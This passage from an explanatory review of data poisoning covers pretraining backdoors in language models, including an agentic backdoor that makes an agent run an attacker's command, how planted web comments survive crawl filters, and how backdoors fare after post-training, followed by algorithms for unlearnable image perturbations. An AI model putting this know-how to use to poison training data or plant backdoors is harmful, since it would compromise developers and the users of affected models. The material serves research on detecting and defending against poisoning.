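| 10,000 | 92% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 92% | 2% |
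| 1,000,000 | 92% | 0.02% |

The step size and curvature are arbitrary, so only the contrast between the columns is meaningful. The same model takes one step per update, which would explain why putting many poisoned documents in one batch uses them inefficiently. It would also explain why higher learning rates help the attacker. In one fine-tuning experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, raising the learning rate sixteenfold reduced the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

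This explanation is an inference, because Souly and colleagues did not vary how often the trigger appeared in clean text. A direct test would be to add the trigger, followed by normal writing, to some clean documents. If the explanation is right, the number of poisoned documents needed should rise with the number of clean documents containing the trigger. The explanation is consistent with the Lethal Dose Conjecture, under which a learner tolerates less poison on inputs about which the clean data provide little information.

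The number of poisoned documents needed may start to grow at scales larger than Souly and colleagues tested, because training on clean text weakened the backdoor. In their 13-billion-parameter run, a poisoned document appeared about once every billion tokens. In a corpus of ten trillion tokens, 250 documents would be 40 billion tokens apart, and the model might forget much of each one before training on the next.

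### Poison without a trigger on a narrow subject

If poisoning with a trigger works because no other text contradicts it, the trigger should not be essential. A false claim about a subject that few documents discuss should behave in much the same way. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) provides relevant data, although its experiment had another purpose.

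They planted short exchanges that favoured one company over a rival, such as one car maker over another, in the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to statements favouring the promoted company than to the same statements with the names swapped. Clean models did so about half the time.

Each model trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, so at the same share of poison, a large model trained on far more poisoned tokens than a small one. The table pairs runs with similar amounts of poison but a tenfold difference in share. The last column gives the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, measured before post-training.

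| Parameters | Poison share | Poisoned tokens | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 |

In two of the three pairs, the effect was nearly the same despite the difference in share, and in the third, the larger share had a larger effect. The amount of poison seems to predict the effect fairly well even without a trigger, provided the claim is narrow. However, model size differed within each pair, and larger models may learn more from the same text, which could hide some of the effect of dilution.

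A planted preference affects every user who asks about those companies, so it is between a backdoor and general damage in scope. Lowering a model's quality on all text is a much broader aim, and clean training documents counteract it on every topic.

### What the theory of easy backdoors predicts

Seddik and Seddik present their single-neuron model as a mechanism for the constant number of poisoned documents, but it explains only part of the result. Let π be the poisoned fraction of one class and α the distance the trigger shifts an input. If the neuron can only combine fixed features, poison tilts its decision boundary by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger also shifts the input by α, so its total effect on the output is proportional to πα². To keep that effect constant as π falls, the attacker must increase α in proportion to π^(−1/2).

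A neuron that can learn a new feature develops a detector for the trigger. If π is the poisoned fraction and α is the trigger strength, the detector's weight grows as πα² and its response to a triggered input grows as α². The total effect is therefore proportional to πα⁴, so α needs to grow only as π^(−1/4) to keep the effect constant as π shrinks. On MNIST, with 1% of one class poisoned and a trigger of strength 1, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with the learned feature and 15% without it.

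The theory depends on the poisoned fraction π, which shrinks as 1/n when a fixed number of the n training examples are poisoned. With feature learning, the necessary trigger strength then grows as n^(1/4). Souly and colleagues used about 22 times as much training data for their 13-billion-parameter model as for their 600-million-parameter model, so the theory would require a trigger 2.2 times stronger, or 4.7 times stronger without feature learning. They used the same trigger throughout and saw no clear weakening of the attack.

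The theory therefore predicts that clean data slowly dilutes the poison, whereas the experiments found almost no dilution. One possible reason is that attack success levels off when the trigger is very strong, which would hide a modest loss of strength. Another is that clean inputs in the theory vary randomly along the trigger's direction, so they always provide some evidence about it, whereas a rare trigger string is absent from clean text. The theory's model also has one neuron and a squared-error loss, so close numerical agreement with a language model would be surprising.

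### Harder behaviours and post-training

Producing gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach a model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cautions that Souly and colleagues' largest model was much smaller than leading models, and that their result does not prove 250 documents could install a complex policy for stealing data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder behaviour, a backdoor meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choice. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them on clean data to act as agents that operate a computer through typed commands. They gave each agent 32 attempts at every prompt and counted the attack as successful if any attempt produced the command.

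At a poison share of 0.1%, the attack's success rate rose steeply with model size. With the more effective of the two kinds of trigger, the rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Poisoning did not affect general ability. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

When Hu and colleagues cut the poisoned share of the largest model's pretraining data from 0.1% to 0.0005%, using the less effective trigger, the backdoor's success fell from 20.0% of prompts to 1.4%. The 1.4% comes from a single run. The smaller share was 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, but these documents were much shorter, so the total of about 500,000 tokens was similar.

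This does not contradict the claim that a constant number of poisoned documents is enough, because Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text and so did not separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. It does suggest that the number needed depends heavily on the behaviour being implanted. Post-training may also explain some of the difference, since Hu and colleagues tested their agents after post-training, while Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish backdoor directly after pretraining.

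How well a backdoor survives post-training depends on whether that training opposes the planted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found that the gibberish backdoor survived ordinary post-training, but a backdoor for complying with harmful requests did not clearly survive training to refuse them. Souly and colleagues almost eliminated the language switch in Pythia with 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, which directly opposed the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know about a backdoor is unlikely to choose examples that oppose it so directly.

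No one has tested whether a 250-document gibberish backdoor would survive. Its 420,000 tokens would make up about 0.0004% of Zhang and colleagues' corpus. That is between 0.001%, where their attack clearly persisted, and 0.0001%, the next share they tried.

### How much planted text reaches the corpus

All these experiments start with the poison already in the training set. An outsider has to get it there through the open web, and developers discard most of what they crawl. Graf and colleagues estimated how much text planted in the public comment sections of web pages would be lost this way. To avoid harming real sites, they added the text to saved copies of pages, then processed them with the tools used to build Dolma 3, an openly documented training corpus.

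They detected comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. On pages with comments, the planted text survived conversion to plain text 71.9% of the time. Filters for format, language and quality then kept 5.5% of these pages. Multiplying the three figures gives a chance of about 0.13% that text planted on a given page reaches the final corpus. They estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus.

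Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, only slightly more often than poisoned pages, so the filters were not detecting the poison. Text planted through automated advertisements was much less likely to reach the training data, because their main content never appeared in the plain text that crawlers collect.

A page that reaches the corpus this way is also much weaker poison than one of Souly and colleagues' documents, so the two should not be counted as equivalent. Graf and colleagues' planted comments averaged under 40 words on a page of other text, while the documents in the 250-document experiment averaged 1,680 tokens, many of them gibberish.

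Some developers also use a language model to rewrite web text before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about companies. The gibberish attack, which has the best evidence that a fixed number of documents is enough, is therefore among the easiest to remove this way. The planted claims were more likely to reach the model, but post-training weakened their effect. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model with 0.1% poison, the bias towards the promoted company fell from 19.0 percentage points to 2.6.

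All of these survival rates come from one public crawl and one set of filters, and commercial developers may use different ones.

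## Perturbing every training example

In nearly all the experiments so far, clean examples stayed in the training set and limited what the poison could do. An attacker who can alter the whole set doesn't face that limit. Adding a small perturbation to every CIFAR-10 training image can reduce a deep network's test accuracy from about 95% to roughly the 10% expected from guessing, or even lower.

Those who perturb every training example usually own the data. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, consider someone who posts photographs online and wants to stop companies from training face recognition systems on them. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* gives the example of a social media company that perturbs its users' pictures before anyone scrapes them. In both cases, the owner perturbs each image once, before publication, and cannot control the training that follows.

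This setting also changes the reachability condition. When the poison share λ is 1, there is no clean gradient for the perturbed images to cancel, so their average gradient only has to be zero at the damaged model.

### How much each image may change

The owner replaces each image x with x + δ and keeps its label. The perturbation δ must be small enough for the picture to remain usable. The most common rule is

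‖δ‖∞ ≤ r, with r = 8/255,

which means that no entry of δ may exceed r. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so each may change by at most 8, which people hardly notice.

Sample-wise noise gives every image its own perturbation, while class-wise noise gives all images of a class the same one, which directly reveals the label. *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier results in which ResNet-18 still reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training with sample-wise random noise, but only about 10% with class-wise random noise. However, class-wise noise is easier to discover, because averaging the images of a class exposes it. Huang and colleagues found that a developer could avoid much of the damage from class-wise random noise by stopping training early, at around the 15th pass over the data.

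### Error-minimizing noise

Huang and colleagues designed noise that makes images look as if the network has already learned them. They solve

minimize over θ and δ₁, …, δₙ the average of ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ), subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ r.

This method optimizes both the noise and the network's parameters to lower the training loss, whereas the min-max attack optimizes the poison to have a high training loss. An image whose loss is already close to zero produces almost no gradient, so the network learns little from its content.

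For sample-wise noise on CIFAR-10, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Train a surrogate model for ten steps on the images with their current perturbations.
2. Adjust each image's perturbation in 20 small steps that lower the surrogate's loss, and cut back any entry that exceeds the bound.
3. Repeat until the surrogate misclassifies fewer than 1% of the perturbed images.

Each small step is δ ← δ − α·sign(∇ℓ), where ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels and α is a tenth of r. Huang and colleagues keep the training in step 1 short because the noise is otherwise less effective. A surrogate trained for longer would probably learn the images themselves, leaving little loss for the noise to remove.

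Class-wise noise uses a single perturbation for all images of a class, adjusted using each image in turn. A fifth of the training set is enough to design it. Generating class-wise noise took about 10% as long as training a model, while generating sample-wise noise took 60% as long.

The noise also works on networks other than the surrogate. Sample-wise noise designed on ResNet-18 reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 18.89% for ResNet-50 and 29.00% for VGG-11, an older and simpler network. Class-wise noise designed on ImageNet pictures of objects similar to those in CIFAR-10 reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of three networks to around 10%. An owner can therefore design the noise without the developer's network or the rest of the developer's data.

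### Error-maximizing noise

An adversarial example is an image with a small perturbation that makes a trained network misclassify it. Attackers normally use such images against a finished model, but *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* uses them as training data. The owner first trains a surrogate on clean images, fixes its parameters at θ\*, and then solves

maximize over δ₁, …, δₙ the sum of ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ; θ\*), subject to ‖δᵢ‖∞ ≤ r.

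Fixing θ\* removes the bilevel problem because the owner never has to predict what a victim will learn. The owner takes 250 gradient steps on each image and keeps its original label.

A class-targeted version pushes every image of a class towards the same wrong class. If π(y) is the wrong class assigned to class y, the owner minimizes the sum of ℓ(xᵢ + δᵢ, π(yᵢ); θ\*).

The two versions worked about equally well on CIFAR-10. On the full ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, the untargeted version left ResNet-18 with 36.63% accuracy and the class-targeted version left it with 1.45%. The researchers suggest that untargeted perturbations push images into relatively few classes, so the perturbations carry little information about an image's label and the network ignores them. Even with r halved to 4/255, the class-targeted version reduced accuracy to 3.57%.

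Huang and colleagues had reported that sample-wise error-maximizing noise could not stop a network from learning. They used 20 gradient steps instead of 250 and did not account for the random crops and flips that developers apply during training, which may explain some of the disagreement.

### A generator and a formula for wide networks

DeepConfuse, the generator-based attack mentioned earlier, tackles the bilevel problem more directly. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, train a network g with parameters φ that takes a clean image and outputs its perturbation. They look for the φ that

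maximizes the loss on clean images of f(θ\*), where θ\* minimizes the loss on the images x + g(x; φ).

Alternating updates between the generator and the classifier was unstable, so Feng and colleagues instead train a classifier on perturbed images and record its weights at each step. They then return to each recorded state, take one trial step on perturbed images (unrolling with a length of one), and change φ to raise the loss on clean images after that step. They repeat this for 500 classifiers, each with new random weights. According to *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, training the generator takes five to seven days on a GPU even for simple datasets.

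Neural tangent generalization attacks replace the victim's training with a formula. They rely on the neural tangent kernel, which for two inputs x and x′ is

K(x, x′) = E[∇f(x; θ) · ∇f(x′; θ)],

where the gradients are with respect to the network's parameters and the average is over random initial weights. K measures how far a training step on one input changes the prediction for the other. In an extremely wide network K stays almost constant during training, so the average prediction after any training time t has an explicit formula. For squared error, the predictions on validation images V after training on images D with labels Y are

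K(V, D) · K(D, D)⁻¹ · (I − e^(−ηtK(D, D))) · Y,

where η is the learning rate. The owner can differentiate this expression with respect to the pixels of D without training anything. However, real networks have limited width, and the kernel matrix for all of CIFAR-10 would have 2.5 billion entries.

Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) review later findings on the method in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*. In one comparison, the method took 5.2 hours to generate its noise, compared with about half an hour for error-maximizing noise. In another, ResNet-18 still reached 40.78% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They credit the method as the first of its kind to work without knowledge of the victim's architecture, but conclude that several newer methods protect data better.

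### Perturbations that need no surrogate

Autoregressive noise, introduced by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, requires no network at all. To make it, they fill the first two rows and columns of a grid with random numbers, then slide a 3 × 3 window across the grid. The last number in each window is a weighted sum of the other eight:

xₜ = β₁xₜ₋₁ + β₂xₜ₋₂ + … + β₈xₜ₋₈.

Each class has its own weights β for each colour channel. The random starting values differ between images, so the noise is sample-wise even though all images of a class follow the same rule. Finally, the method discards the starting rows and columns and scales the noise to a fixed length. On CIFAR-10 this length is 1 for pixel values from 0 to 1, which corresponds to a typical change of about 4.6 on a scale of 0 to 255. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues used the same weights for three datasets with ten classes each.

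*CUDA* (Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi, 2023) blurs the images instead of adding noise. Each class has a randomly chosen filter that replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of its neighbours. One weight is 1 and the rest are small random numbers. The blur is not constrained by a per-pixel limit such as 8/255, and it can be plainly visible on larger pictures.

### Accuracy when nothing is clean

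The table gives accuracy on clean test images after training on a fully perturbed set. The victim model is ResNet-18 for every attack except DeepConfuse, where it is a small convolutional network. The figures for autoregressive noise and CUDA come from a later comparison in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2024).

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, perturbed | Larger images | Clean | Perturbed |
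|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 94.77% | 19.93% | ImageNet, 100 classes | 60.42% | 12.20% |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 94.95% | 16.42% | ImageNet, 100 classes | 76.52% | 2.70% |
| Error-maximizing | 94.56% | 6.25% | ImageNet, all classes | 66.56% | 36.63% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 94.56% | 7.25% | ImageNet, all classes | 66.56% | 1.45% |
| DeepConfuse | 77.28% | 28.77% | ImageNet, 2 classes | 88.5% | 54.2% |
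| Autoregressive | 93.86% | 10.95% | – | – | – |
| CUDA | 93.86% | 21.89% | ImageNet, 100 classes | 77.66% | 6.10% |

Huang and colleagues bounded the changes at 16/255 on ImageNet, and Feng and colleagues bounded them at about 25/255. The two-class ImageNet test had only 2,600 training images and 100 test images, and guessing would score 50%, so it is weak evidence about large datasets. The full ImageNet results are much stronger evidence that a large training set does not protect a network by itself.

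The ranking of the methods is less certain than the size of the effect. Hapuarachchi and Xiong took a pretrained ResNet-50 and trained it on CIFAR-10 images perturbed in different ways. It reached 30.76% accuracy with error-minimizing noise, 40.21% with DeepConfuse, 55.32% with the neural tangent attack, 57.95% with autoregressive noise and 76.56% with error-maximizing noise. Autoregressive and error-maximizing noise therefore did the least damage here, although they did the most on CIFAR-10 in the table above. One possible reason is that this network started with useful features from pretraining, whereas the others started from random weights.

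### Training without labels

A developer may also train on images without using their labels, which is called self-supervised learning. In a common method, SimCLR, the network learns to give similar features to two altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. The accuracy of a linear classifier trained on those features then measures how useful they are.

Most perturbations designed for labelled training work poorly here. Huang, Styborski and colleagues compared eight attacks from 2021 to 2023 with their own, imperfect restoration, which blurs the images as CUDA does and then partly reverses the blur with a second filter for each class. The table gives some of their results on CIFAR-10. Contrastive poisoning is an earlier attack designed for self-supervised learning.

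| Perturbation | Accuracy, training with labels | Accuracy, self-supervised training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.86% | 90.55% |
| Error-minimizing | 32.53% | 88.45% |
| Autoregressive | 10.95% | 86.86% |
| Error-maximizing | 12.45% | 75.77% |
| Contrastive poisoning | 93.59% | 73.08% |
| CUDA | 21.89% | 66.58% |
| Imperfect restoration | 10.39% | 43.24% |

Huang, Styborski and colleagues attribute the weak results to the altered copies. The network learns to ignore whatever cropping, flipping and colour changes can disrupt, including most fine noise. A blur, which extends over the whole picture, survives these changes better. On 100 ImageNet classes, CUDA lowered self-supervised accuracy from 70.96% to 26.12%, and imperfect restoration lowered it to 9.30%.

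Hapuarachchi and Xiong report that other researchers have adapted error-minimizing noise to text and to images with captions, and CUDA to audio. They list protecting text as a direction for further work on neural tangent attacks, which have mostly dealt with images so far.

### What a clean remainder restores

The damage nearly disappears when some of the images stay clean. Huang and colleagues perturbed a random part of CIFAR-10, trained a ResNet-18 on the mixture, and compared it with one trained on the clean part alone.

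| Perturbed share | Clean images left | Mixture, sample-wise noise | Mixture, class-wise noise | Clean part alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50,000 | – | – | 94.95% |
| 20% | 40,000 | 94.38% | 94.24% | 93.75% |
| 40% | 30,000 | 93.10% | 92.99% | 92.56% |
| 60% | 20,000 | 91.90% | 91.10% | 89.77% |
| 80% | 10,000 | 86.85% | 87.23% | 84.30% |
| 100% | 0 | 19.93% | 16.42% | – |

Leaving a fifth of the images clean raised accuracy by 67 points with sample-wise noise. The clean images account for most of the recovery, because training on 10,000 clean images alone reaches 84.30% (last column). The perturbed images raised accuracy slightly in these mixtures, so the accuracy lost relative to a fully clean set came from having fewer clean images.

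Error-maximizing noise gave similar results. Training on 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images gave 82.30% accuracy, and adding the 45,000 perturbed images raised it to 85.34%. On ImageNet, with a tenth of the images clean, adding the perturbed images raised accuracy from 45.18% to 47.81%. When half the images were clean, adding the perturbed half lowered accuracy by 0.28 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.59 on ImageNet. Huang, Styborski and colleagues found the same pattern for every attack they tested this way, including the surrogate-free ones. With 80% of CIFAR-10 perturbed, accuracy ranged from 85.70% to 88.11%.

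The one-parameter example from earlier sections shows no such recovery. With h = 1, the trained θ is 2 + 10λ, so reducing the poison share λ from 100% to 80% only moves θ from 12 to 10. That model has to fit clean and poisoned examples with a single number, whereas a deep network can fit both kinds by using the perturbation when an image has one and the image's content otherwise.

Clean images push a network to learn image content because it can't use perturbations to label them. Suppose a network relies entirely on the perturbations as a shortcut to the labels. If every image is perturbed, it can reach 100% training accuracy this way, and nothing in the training loss pushes it to learn more. If 10,000 of the 50,000 images are clean, it has to guess their labels and, with ten classes, gets about 9,000 wrong. Learning what the objects look like then reduces the loss on thousands of images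 at once.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether networks trained on mixtures of clean and perturbed images respond to the perturbations. They added one class's noise to test images of other classes and counted how often the network switched its prediction to that class. With class-wise error-maximizing noise on only 20% of the training images, it switched more than 75% of the time. With error-minimizing noise, a similar rate required perturbing at least 80% of the training images. The perturbation can therefore act like a backdoor trigger in a network that still classifies ordinary images well.

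These experiments show that the resistance of deep networks depends on the presence of clean data. The same ResNet-18 architecture fails when none of the training images are clean and works well when a fifth of them are, so its depth and spare capacity alone don't protect it. But clean data do not guarantee resistance. In gradient canceling, the poison is designed to counteract the clean images, and without a limit on pixel values it did far more harm at a 3% ratio than these small perturbations did when they covered half the images.

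### Perturbing all of one class

Which images stay clean matters as well as how many. When Huang and colleagues perturbed every bird in CIFAR-10 and left the other nine classes clean, the network failed to learn to recognize birds, while its performance on the other classes hardly changed. With class-wise noise, it misclassified almost all the test birds. Birds are a tenth of the test set, so perturbing only 10% of the training images this way lowers overall accuracy by up to ten points. Perturbing a random 20% lowered it by less than one point. Clean images of other classes evidently could not make up for the missing clean images of birds.

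This is useful to individuals, who control only their own pictures. Huang and colleagues perturbed all the training photographs of 50 people in WebFace, a dataset of faces from 10,575 people. The trained network recognized these 50 people in 16% of clean test photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. In the same setting, error-maximizing noise lowered recognition of the perturbed people to 8%.

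The protection was weaker when the network only had to tell whether two photographs showed the same person. It could still do this fairly well for the 50 people, because it had learned how to compare faces from photographs of the other 10,525. When Huang and colleagues perturbed the whole collection, a standard score for this task fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

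## Why perturbed datasets stop networks from learning useful features

A network trained on a dataset in which every image is perturbed fits its training set almost perfectly but fails on clean images. The usual explanation is that it has learned a shortcut, an easy feature that predicts the labels in the training data but not in clean test data.

Suppose the owner of a photo collection adds a faint pattern to every picture of a cat and to no others. A network trained on the collection can identify every cat picture in it by the pattern alone. New pictures of cats lack the pattern, so a network that relies on it will fail to recognize them.

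The labels in this example are all correct, which distinguishes a shortcut from label noise. If the owner had labelled some cats "dog", those pictures would conflict with the correctly labelled ones, and the network would have to memorize them as exceptions. The pattern creates no such conflict and lets the network fit the labels without learning what cats look like.

An attacker could also use the same pattern as a backdoor trigger by adding it to later inputs. When the pattern is a shortcut, nobody alters the test images, and the network fails because they lack the pattern.

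### The case for linear shortcuts

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) observed in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* that a linear classifier can sort the perturbations by class almost perfectly. They proposed that, because networks tend to learn such easy features and neglect harder ones, a network trained on perturbed images learns the perturbations, which clean test images do not contain. *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (2025) still calls this the predominant explanation.

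To test the first step, they subtracted each clean CIFAR-10 image from its perturbed version, gave the remaining perturbation the image's label and fitted a linear classifier to these perturbations. It reached 100% training accuracy on error-minimizing noise, DeepConfuse, neural tangent perturbations and class-targeted error-maximizing noise, and 91.5% on untargeted error-maximizing noise. It reached only 49.9% on the clean images. The results hardly changed when the surrogate networks used a different type of artificial neuron, so the perturbations' linear separability does not come from the piecewise linear shape of ReLU networks.

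These methods had different objectives, and separability might have been a side effect. Yu and colleagues therefore built perturbations designed only to be separable. They assigned each class a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, scattered random points around the corner, and turned each point into an image made of 8 × 8 blocks of equal pixels. They then scaled these images down so that they typically changed a pixel's value by 6 on the 0–255 scale, and added them to the training pictures. This took under three seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with about an hour for error-minimizing noise.

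Training on images with perturbations generated without any information about the images or the network reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.7% to 13.5% on CIFAR-10, from 74.8% to 9.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 79.7% to 11.0% on 100 ImageNet classes. Such perturbations can do about as much harm as optimized ones.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that linear separability is not sufficient for an attack to succeed, although they conclude that it is. When they generated each pixel of the perturbation separately instead of in blocks, test accuracy stayed high. The random crops and flips of ordinary training probably scrambled the fine patterns, and a shortcut has to survive any processing the developer applies to the images.

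### Effective perturbations that are not linearly separable

In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) repeated the test with newer methods and found that autoregressive noise was a counterexample. The table gives a linear classifier's training accuracy on the perturbations alone and on the perturbed images, followed by ResNet-18's accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 test images after training on the perturbed set.

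| Training data | Linear fit, perturbations | Linear fit, images | ResNet-18 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 53.9% | 94.4% |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 100% | 100% | 24.6% |
| Synthetic blocks | 100% | 100% | 25.8% |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 100% | 62.4% | 8.0% |
| Neural tangent | 100% | 31.5% | 40.8% |
| Autoregressive | 39.6% | 54.0% | 13.8% |

Autoregressive noise is harder for a linear classifier to classify than clean photographs, yet it does more damage than several linearly separable kinds of noise. A two-layer convolutional network can classify it because each class follows its own rule for how neighbouring pixels relate. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that effective perturbations have simplicity in common, rather than linear separability. This keeps most of the shortcut account but makes it harder to test, since what counts as simple depends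 on the network.

The third column matters because a network never sees the perturbations alone. Error-maximizing noise is perfectly separable by itself, but much less so once it is added to the images. The figure for neural tangent perturbations is uncertain because *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 95.0% for the same kind of test.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether more separable perturbations do more harm. Across nine methods, the rank correlation between separability and lost accuracy was 0.03 for the perturbations and 0.28 for the perturbed images. They propose instead measuring the mutual information between a network's features for clean and perturbed images, which is how much can be inferred about one from the other. The reduction in mutual information had a correlation of 0.78 with lost accuracy when harmless random noise was included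 as a tenth method, and 0.70 across the original nine. The correlation of 0.70 is still much stronger than those for separability, but it is less informative about the cause, since a network that has learned to use the perturbations would be expected to represent clean and perturbed images differently.

### Why linear models suffer less

Zhu and colleagues found that error-minimizing noise harmed deep networks more than a linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the linear classifier's accuracy from 39.1% to 32.1%, a three-layer network's from 62.4% to 29.6% and ResNet-18's from 94.5% to 24.2%. This suggests that the perturbations are not only linear shortcuts, which should fool linear classifiers at least as badly as deep networks.

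A theorem in *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) helps to explain this. It concerns a linear classifier trained on data in which a real feature of strength a and a shortcut of strength b both predict every label correctly. Under its assumptions, long training gives the two features weights in proportion to their strengths. The classifier's score for the correct class is then proportional to

a² + b² when the shortcut is present, a² when it is absent, and a² − b² when it points to the wrong class.

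With a = 1 and b = 2, the three scores are 5, 1 and −3. The classifier relies mostly on the shortcut but still classifies clean examples correctly, though with less confidence. In actual images the real feature is noisy, so the smaller score would cause some errors.

This classifier is given the real feature as an input, but a deep network has to learn features such as ears and fur over many training steps. If the pattern has already brought the loss close to zero, little gradient remains for learning them. Zhu and colleagues offer another reason, which is that a deep network can amplify a small perturbation from layer to layer, whereas a linear classifier works directly on the pixels, which the perturbation changes only slightly. On either explanation, depth is a disadvantage here, although it seemed to protect networks when only a few per cent of the data was poisoned.

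### Recovering features by retraining the last layer

A network with low test accuracy may still have learned useful features in its earlier layers. Its last layer may not use them because the shortcut already predicts the training labels.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by training ResNet-18 on perturbed CIFAR-10 images and saving the weights after every pass over the data. They froze all the layers except the last, then trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. As a baseline, they did the same with a network with random weights. The table gives the best result for each kind of perturbation.

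| First training set | Test accuracy with a new last layer | Gain over random features |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 35.97% | – |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 34.09% | −1.88 |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 39.56% | 3.59 |
| Synthetic blocks | 43.31% | 7.34 |
| Neural tangent | 57.12% | 21.15 |
| Autoregressive | 58.73% | 22.76 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 66.79% | 30.82 |
| Error-maximizing, class-targeted | 69.99% | 34.02 |

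Networks trained on six of the 11 perturbed datasets tested learned features at least ten points better than random ones. The claim that networks learn only the shortcut is therefore wrong for many perturbations. It remains plausible for error-minimizing noise, where the learned features were little or no better than random.

With autoregressive and class-wise random noise, the network learned useful features in the first few passes and lost them as training continued, whereas with error-maximizing noise, the features kept improving even though test accuracy stayed below chance.

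These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues chose the saved network with the highest test accuracy. The figures also depend on the architecture. With autoregressive noise, VGG-16 gained only 1.29 points over random features and GoogLeNet lost 7.96, while a vision transformer gained at least seven points from every dataset. The method is also not a practical way to rescue this kind of perturbed dataset, because a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on only 5,000 clean images reaches about 82%, more than any network in the table.

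### Real features under the wrong label

The idea that networks learn only meaningless patterns from perturbed data explains error-maximizing noise least well. A network that had learned only such patterns would guess on clean images and score about 10%, but ResNet-18 scored 6.25% after training on images with error-maximizing noise. A network that does worse than guessing must have learned something about the classes and be applying it wrongly.

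As an alternative explanation, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that ordinary images contain "non-robust features", which help to predict the label but which tiny changes to the image can destroy or replace. Networks use these features even though people do not notice them. When an owner perturbs a dog picture until the surrogate classifies it as a cat, the perturbation may add non-robust cat features. The picture keeps the label "dog", so a network trained on it learns to associate real cat features with dogs.

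*Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* tests this in several ways. Replacing the perturbed images' original labels with the surrogate's wrong ones, so that the perturbed dog was labelled "cat", raised the victim's accuracy on clean images to 75.69%. As predicted, a network trained on dogs perturbed towards cats also classified clean cats as dogs.

Two controls make other explanations less likely. Training on house-number photographs labeled by the surrogate did not give comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that the labels alone do not convey the surrogate's decision boundary. Random noise within the same limit does little harm, which suggests that the problem is not just that perturbed images look too different from clean ones for a network to transfer what it learns.

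*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) agrees that networks can learn from brittle features even when the images look mislabelled. It also describes "adversarial bugs", perturbations that fool a network without adding or removing such features, so brittle features may not explain every error-maximizing perturbation.

There is also evidence that networks learn the perturbations as a shortcut. The perturbations are almost linearly separable, and a ResNet-18 that classified 99.99% of the perturbed training images correctly got only 6.16% of the clean originals right. But networks do not seem to pick up error-maximizing noise immediately. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) finds that this noise does less damage when the victim network trains for fewer passes.

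The two readings are compatible if a shortcut can be a real feature. A brittle cat feature predicts "dog" throughout the perturbed training set and "cat" in clean data. This matches the linear example when the shortcut points to the wrong class and the score falls to −3, rather than when it is absent and the score is 1. That would explain both why accuracy falls below chance and why a new last layer recovers so much of it, since the features are useful once the classifier maps them to the right labels.

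### Why a shortcut needs almost every example

A network cannot use the perturbations to label clean images, so it has to learn their content, and the training loss shows how strong this pressure is at each budget. Suppose each of K equally common classes has its own pattern, the owner adds it to a random share λ of the images, and a network uses nothing but the patterns. Its average loss is then about

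(1 − λ) · log K.

With ten classes, a network that learns only the patterns and guesses on all other images has a loss of zero if every image has a pattern, 0.46 if 80% do, 1.15 if half do and 2.24 if 2.9% do, which is the share at a 3% poison ratio. Guessing on every image gives a loss of 2.30. At a small poison budget, learning the patterns therefore barely lowers the loss, which stays high until the network learns what the objects look like. Those features also classify the perturbed images, whose content still matches their labels.

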